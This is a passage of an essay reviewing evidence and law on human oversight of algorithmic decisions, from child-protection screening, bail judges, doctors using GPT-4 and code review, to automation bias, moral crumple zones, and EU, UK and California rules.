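The strongest evidence for reviewing individual cases comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that scores each case from 1 to 20 using public records. If the program predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen shows that an investigation is mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

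The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong, mainly because database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values. Causing such errors for an experiment would have been unethical, but these accidental ones made it possible to study whether the workers had noticed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker saw with the score the program should have shown.

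When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to the county providing services to the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have been labeled mandatory but its displayed score was more than 12 points too low, workers still sent it for investigation about as often as when the label was correct.

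They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked as mandatory by mistake, although some of the wrongly marked cases may have deserved an investigation for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still see the original records, which were correct even where the score wasn't, and partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Both explanations are plausible, but the study couldn't test them. Because it measured the workers mainly against the corrected score, the study shows that people can compensate for a program that has gone wrong, but not that they would improve on one that was working properly.

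### Judges who overrule a risk score

A study of bail decisions gives a much less favourable picture of human review. In a large city in the eastern United States, a program scored defendants on the risk that they would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and advised judges whether to release or detain them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges, who overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

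It is hard to tell whether the overrides helped, partly because judges differ in how many people they want to release. A lenient judge will see more misconduct even if she judges risk well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the program had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

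The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a defendant in jail would have done if released. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone. By comparing the judges' results, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given score had been released.

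"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than a program when they overrode its bail recommendations. On average, overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% did better than the program. They were no more experienced than their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts that the program had in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more importance to demographic facts such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after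 hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. People can therefore be misled by an irrelevant fact much as language models can.

These judges worked under poor conditions for noticing anything. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. Their results may be weak evidence about reviewers who can ask questions and look things up, but they do show that authority and extra information aren't enough to make up for what machines miss.

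These results are compatible with those from Allegheny County because the call workers there were correcting a program that had the wrong data, while the judges had to improve on one that worked. Angelova and colleagues also mention earlier research which found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and that AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had information about the context of the case.

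### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

Hedges' *g* makes experiments that used different scales comparable by dividing each difference in average performance by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. Across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23.

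Judging by the first figure, a person who is going to decide anyway should have the system's advice. But adding a person to a system that already does the job better will usually make the results worse, judging by the second.

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design, and a system with the same accuracy, for two of its tasks:

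| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

With the birds, people corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they spoiled, but with the hotel reviews they spoiled four more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system. Someone who knows birds can see that the system has mistaken a crow for a blackbird, whereas people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging who is right when they disagree with the system.

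This creates a problem for the argument from relevance. Organisations are most likely to adopt a system where it does better than their staff, which is also where staff are least able to correct it. But a system that does better on average can still do worse in rare cases. A person who is worse than a formula at predicting who will go to the cinema is still right that someone with a broken leg won't go. The experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because researchers usually give the person and the system the same information.

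Many of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which includes language models. It draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and the results are much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

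AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The overall result agrees with the earlier analysis, which people carried out, so a serious error in it is less likely. The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so its results reflect the models of a year or two ago more than the latest ones.

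### Doctors with a language model

Trials with doctors show that the results can depend on the task. In a trial published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written descriptions. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors who had GPT-4 often ignored its answers or didn't know how to prompt it.

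The same group published a second trial in Nature Medicine in 2025, on decisions about how to manage a patient's care. Of the 92 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than the rest, and roughly the same as GPT-4 alone. Here doctors did benefit from the model, but there was no clear sign that they improved on its answers.

Written cases leave out much of what a doctor could contribute. The writer has already decided which facts to include, so nobody has to notice that the patient is limping or that his wife keeps answering for him. The trials therefore test how well doctors and models reason from relevant facts more than how well they find them. A doctor at the bedside may add more than these scores suggest. But GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so doctors have fewer reasoning errors left to correct.

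### Why people stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can lead reviewers to miss errors they would otherwise easily recognise. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a pilot relies on cockpit alerts instead of watching the instruments. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient's notes show to be unnecessary.

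*Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) describes a fatal example. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. The car had been driving well, and she was mostly looking at her phone. The software tried several times to classify a woman crossing the road with a bicycle, but never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee looked up and tried to swerve too late, and the car hit and killed the woman.

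The employee could have taken control, and anyone watching the road would probably have recognised a person with a bicycle. The premises of the argument for review were true, but she wasn't watching the road. Her inattention was partly a result of the system's reliability. If a system makes one error in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, she will find about one error every two working weeks. Every other check will seem like a waste of time, and few people stay alert under those conditions.

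People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a system's advice after seeing it go wrong. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks like flying and diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do. The bail judges, who overrode many recommendations to detain, fit this pattern.

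Reviewers may also lose the skill that their review depends on. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes, such as in the mix of patients or the number of examinations, may explain the drop. But if loss of skill was the cause, it affected experienced doctors within months.

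The skill would disappear more slowly, and the loss would be harder to detect, if new staff never acquired it, as Boden feared. The Allegheny County workers had worked without a score before the program arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started afterwards would have caught the same errors. If not, a trial showing that review works in the first year is weak evidence that it will still work in the tenth.

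### More output than people can read

A reviewer also needs time, and AI systems can produce work much faster than people can check it. Programmers normally submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

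Output per programmer eventually doubled. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

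Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Because there were many more pull requests afterward, the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals a month, while the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three. A reviewer may approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, or after barely looking.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up repairs. Much of the earlier human review may have done little to prevent errors, the AI reviewers may have prevented them just as well, or the damage may take longer to appear. The researchers note that their measures miss many defects and do not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied a single company that was unusually enthusiastic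 about AI, so other companies may see smaller changes.

Even if the quality held up, the case shows how human review can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The company's target counted pull requests, which increased, but it didn't measure how much of the code people read, so it couldn't show that they were reading less.

### Where review is worth having

The studies agree most on the value of information that the system doesn't have. The call workers could see the correct records, people who knew how hospitals treat asthma could explain the pneumonia data, and the skilled judges used facts that were not in the score. A hospital that wants doctors to catch a model's mistakes should therefore have them examine the patient, not just read the summary the model was given. As models get access to more records, reviewers will have fewer facts of their own to add, but someone will still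 have to enter how a patient looks or how a caller sounded.

A reviewer with enough time can look for facts the machine missed. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite links time pressure and complex tasks to automation bias. Reviewing half the cases properly may therefore be better than glancing at all of them, if someone chooses that half well.

Reviewers also need to find out whether their overrides were right. A bail judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court, so a judge who is too cautious gets no sign of it. Organisations can record overrides and count how many corrected errors, but assessing an individual reviewer this way takes a long time. The judges in the bail study averaged about 110 overrides each, and Angelova and colleagues still found most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

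Public pressure is a poor substitute for this kind of feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their earlier behavior. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had a reason to avoid blame for releasing someone dangerous, but no new information about who was dangerous.

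People can use their limited review time better if they take the cases the system is least sure of. Suppose again that a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that people working alone would be right in 80%. Suppose also that the 200 cases the system is least sure of contain 70 of its 100 errors. If people decide those 200, they get 160 right, and the system gets 770 of the other 800 right, for a total of 930. If the 200 cases were chosen at random, the system would get 720 of its 800 right, and the total would be only 880.

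The gain depends on people doing reasonably well on the uncertain cases, which may be difficult for them too. If they were right in only 130 of the 200, they would do no better than the system. There is also little evidence from real use. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than people or AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than the others, though they may also have differed in other ways.

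A system's uncertainty is least useful for identifying the cases that motivated the argument for review. A formula that has no data on the professor's broken leg will assign a high probability to his going to the cinema. Likewise, most of the models that Li and colleagues examined strongly favoured walking to the car wash. If a system refers only its uncertain cases, reviewers will not see errors like these, so they also need to check a random sample of the other cases. In the example, a sample of 50 from the 800 cases that the system did not refer would contain about two of the 30 errors among them. Correcting two decisions achieves little, but one of them may reveal a fault like the asthma rule, which someone can then fix for every later patient.

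## Responsibility and the law on human oversight

Even if an AI system became so accurate that reviewers could only make its results worse, many people would still want a human judge to sentence them, or a human official to decide whether they keep their home. Weizenbaum thought some decisions belonged to people no matter how capable computers became. Defenders of this view argue that somebody has to answer for a decision, that the person affected should get a hearing, and that whoever decides should be open to reasons. These arguments would apply even if the machine never misjudged what was relevant.

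### Answering, hearing and giving reasons

If an official wrongly stops a family's benefits, the family can demand an explanation and the official may lose her job. A program can't lose its job or be ashamed. This is a good argument for making a person responsible, but that person needn't make every decision. A car manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes even though its directors don't inspect each car. The head of an agency could be responsible for a computer system in the same way, provided she can find out how it works and stop using it.

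The argument for a hearing is partly about accuracy. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it. If the records were wrong, perfect judgement of relevance would not have helped Taylor, so she needed a way to correct them. But a program could also take her statement and check it.

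The remaining argument for human review is that people want to be heard by a person. Huq doubts that human contact always protects dignity, because a hurried official can humiliate an applicant by reviewing their failings. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He suggests that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". That seems too dismissive when someone faces ten years in prison. Some research also found that people are more likely to obey the law after an official has listened to them, though other researchers challenged the evidence. A benefits office could let applicants choose between a person and a machine, since people evidently differ in what they find humiliating.

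Openness to reasons matters when someone has a reason that the rules didn't anticipate. Suppose a tenant faces eviction because he missed his rent while caring for his dying father. Huq replies that if the law lists exactly which facts count, as a speed limit does, a new reason can't change the result, whether a person or a machine decides. The tenant is then asking for mercy, which nobody has a right to. But many laws use open terms such as "reasonable" or "dangerous", and Huq accepts that machines aren't suited to decisions with an ethical component, which make up much of what courts do.

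A person can sign a decision without considering the reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes, so a claimant might receive a signed explanation whose reasons the referee had never considered.

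Another objection to machines is that they judge people by statistics about groups. Huq illustrates the difference between statistical evidence and evidence about the individual case with a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone who knows only this can guess that the screen is blue now, but looking at it would give them evidence that would have been different if the screen were red. A court that convicted people because 90% of their group were guilty would convict them whatever they had done, so its penalties would give them no reason to obey the law. This is a strong objection to using group statistics to assign blame, but a weaker one to using them to make predictions. Machines can also use evidence about the individual.

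### When the human decision is worse

In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Families whose defective pipes stayed in the ground as a result gained nothing from having a person make the choice.

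Huq mainly objects that a right to a human decision can harm the people it is meant to protect. He borrows the phrase "undue process" for review that adds more errors than it removes. His example is criminal sentencing in the United States, where federal judges had to follow numerical guidelines until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial differences grew too.

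Letting only people with unfavourable decisions appeal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a program refuses 300 benefit claims, 30 of them wrongly, and 100 claimants appeal. The reviewer grants 80% of the deserving appeals and 20% of the others. If all 30 people with good claims appeal, the reviewer corrects 24 errors and makes 14 new ones. But Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals more than the strength of their case does. If only ten of the 30 appeal, along with 90 others, the reviewer corrects eight errors and makes 18 new ones.

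Those appeals are still worth having if refusing a deserving family does, say, three times as much harm as paying an undeserving one. Huq is right that the mistaken payments do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need, but this doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit of the appeals.

He proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". By this he broadly means that the system has sound training data and meets the usual industry standards, not just that its confidence matches its results. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments for machines that start from the flaws of human decisions. They hold that decisions about people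 involve special emotional and moral considerations. These may well justify accepting somewhat less consistent sentencing, but they hardly apply to finding pipes.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

It would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a machine they have no control over. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for the harm such weapons did. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their own actions and derived two conditions for meaningful human control from it.

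The tracking condition requires that a system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk failed this condition, because its designers wanted hospitals to admit the patients who most needed care.

The tracing condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A Nevada referee who signs a ruling without knowing how the software reached it would not satisfy this condition, though someone else at the agency might.

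The tracking condition makes relevance part of responsibility. A system that overlooks decisive facts isn't under meaningful control, no matter how many people approve its output. A system can also be under control without anyone approving each action. An airbag inflates before the driver could agree to it, but it responds to the relevant fact, a crash, and its engineers can answer for how it works.

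The tracking condition does not specify whose interests the system should serve. It refers to the reasons of designers and deployers, so patients and defendants depend on the designers and deployers recognising moral duties towards them. A bank, for example, might have excellent control over a system that treats its customers badly.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish explains that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

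During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water. The operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

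Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the automatic system gave the pilots control and switched off some of its protections. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

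Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the cause before the accidents became public, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame right after a widely reported accident, when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

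The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description. Uber's software had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, however, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was likely not at fault and that the employee in the driver's seat might face charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. She was not blameless, since she was looking at her phone, but Elish's analysis shows how a company can design a job that people do badly and then have an employee take most of the blame.

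A law that requires only a person's signature complicates the argument that somebody has to answer for each decision, because an organisation can give the job to a junior employee with five minutes per case and no real power to refuse. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they have the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

### European and British law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

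As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that overseers have the necessary competence.

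Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

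The word "solely" could have let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. Under official guidance, such token approval does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

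The ruling focuses on what determines the outcome, not on who formally announces it. But it doesn't ensure that a human reviewer will do better than the score. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the purposes behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has achieved none of them. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

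Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. More people now depend on asking for a review after a decision, which favours those who know how to complain.

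### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which will apply from 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to fire or discipline a worker by relying *solely* on an automated system, but lets them rely *primarily* on one if a person corroborates the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* overstated the law when it reported that employers may no longer rely on AI to decide to fire someone.

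According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the reviewer has to use the information behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The worker must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, and can ask for a description of the data about them that it used.

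National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. Her file shows that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't fire her on the basis of the report. This is a broken-leg case, in which the software is missing a decisive fact, and the law directs the reviewer to the records likely to contain it. Someone who only had to approve the report might never open the file.

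Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The new law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, and the duty to corroborate applies only if the employer relied primarily on the system. An employer may therefore claim that the software was only one of several factors, which a dismissed worker would find hard to disprove.

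### Whether oversight rules assume too much

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, they assume that people can oversee the algorithms as intended, although most evidence suggests they can't. Second, they make faulty systems seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when anyone objects, and both the agency and the software vendor can avoid responsibility.

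Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

In Nevada, for example, the agency could first mix 40 drafts with known errors into 400 sound ones and give referees five minutes for each. This would measure how many errors they catch, which a rule requiring only a signature would not do. If they caught only ten of the 40, the agency would have to give them more time, find another safeguard or abandon the plan.

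Under Green's proposal, voters might approve a system that treats an unpopular group badly. Approval can also become outdated when the software or the people it assesses change, so an agency would have to repeat the tests. And the proposal is for governments, whereas California's law is about private employers, whose decisions the public doesn't normally vote on.

Defenders of individual review can accept Green's proposal. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for a right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. Approval in advance can establish that a background check is wrong about one applicant in 100, but not that Catherine Taylor is that applicant. The Allegheny County call workers also showed that people can catch some faults that nobody found before a system went into use. Their results would count as evidence under Green's proposal, which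 allows human oversight wherever it works.

A right to contest also partly avoids automation bias, because the reviewer has a particular claim to check, from a person who knows the facts and has a strong motive to present them. Huq's worry about who appeals still applies, but an agency can reduce the problem by making appeals simple and helping people file them. Huq also accepts that reviewing individual cases may help to diagnose faults in the system. If several successful appeals come from people whom a background check confused with someone of the same name, the agency can correct the matching for everyone, including those who never appealed.
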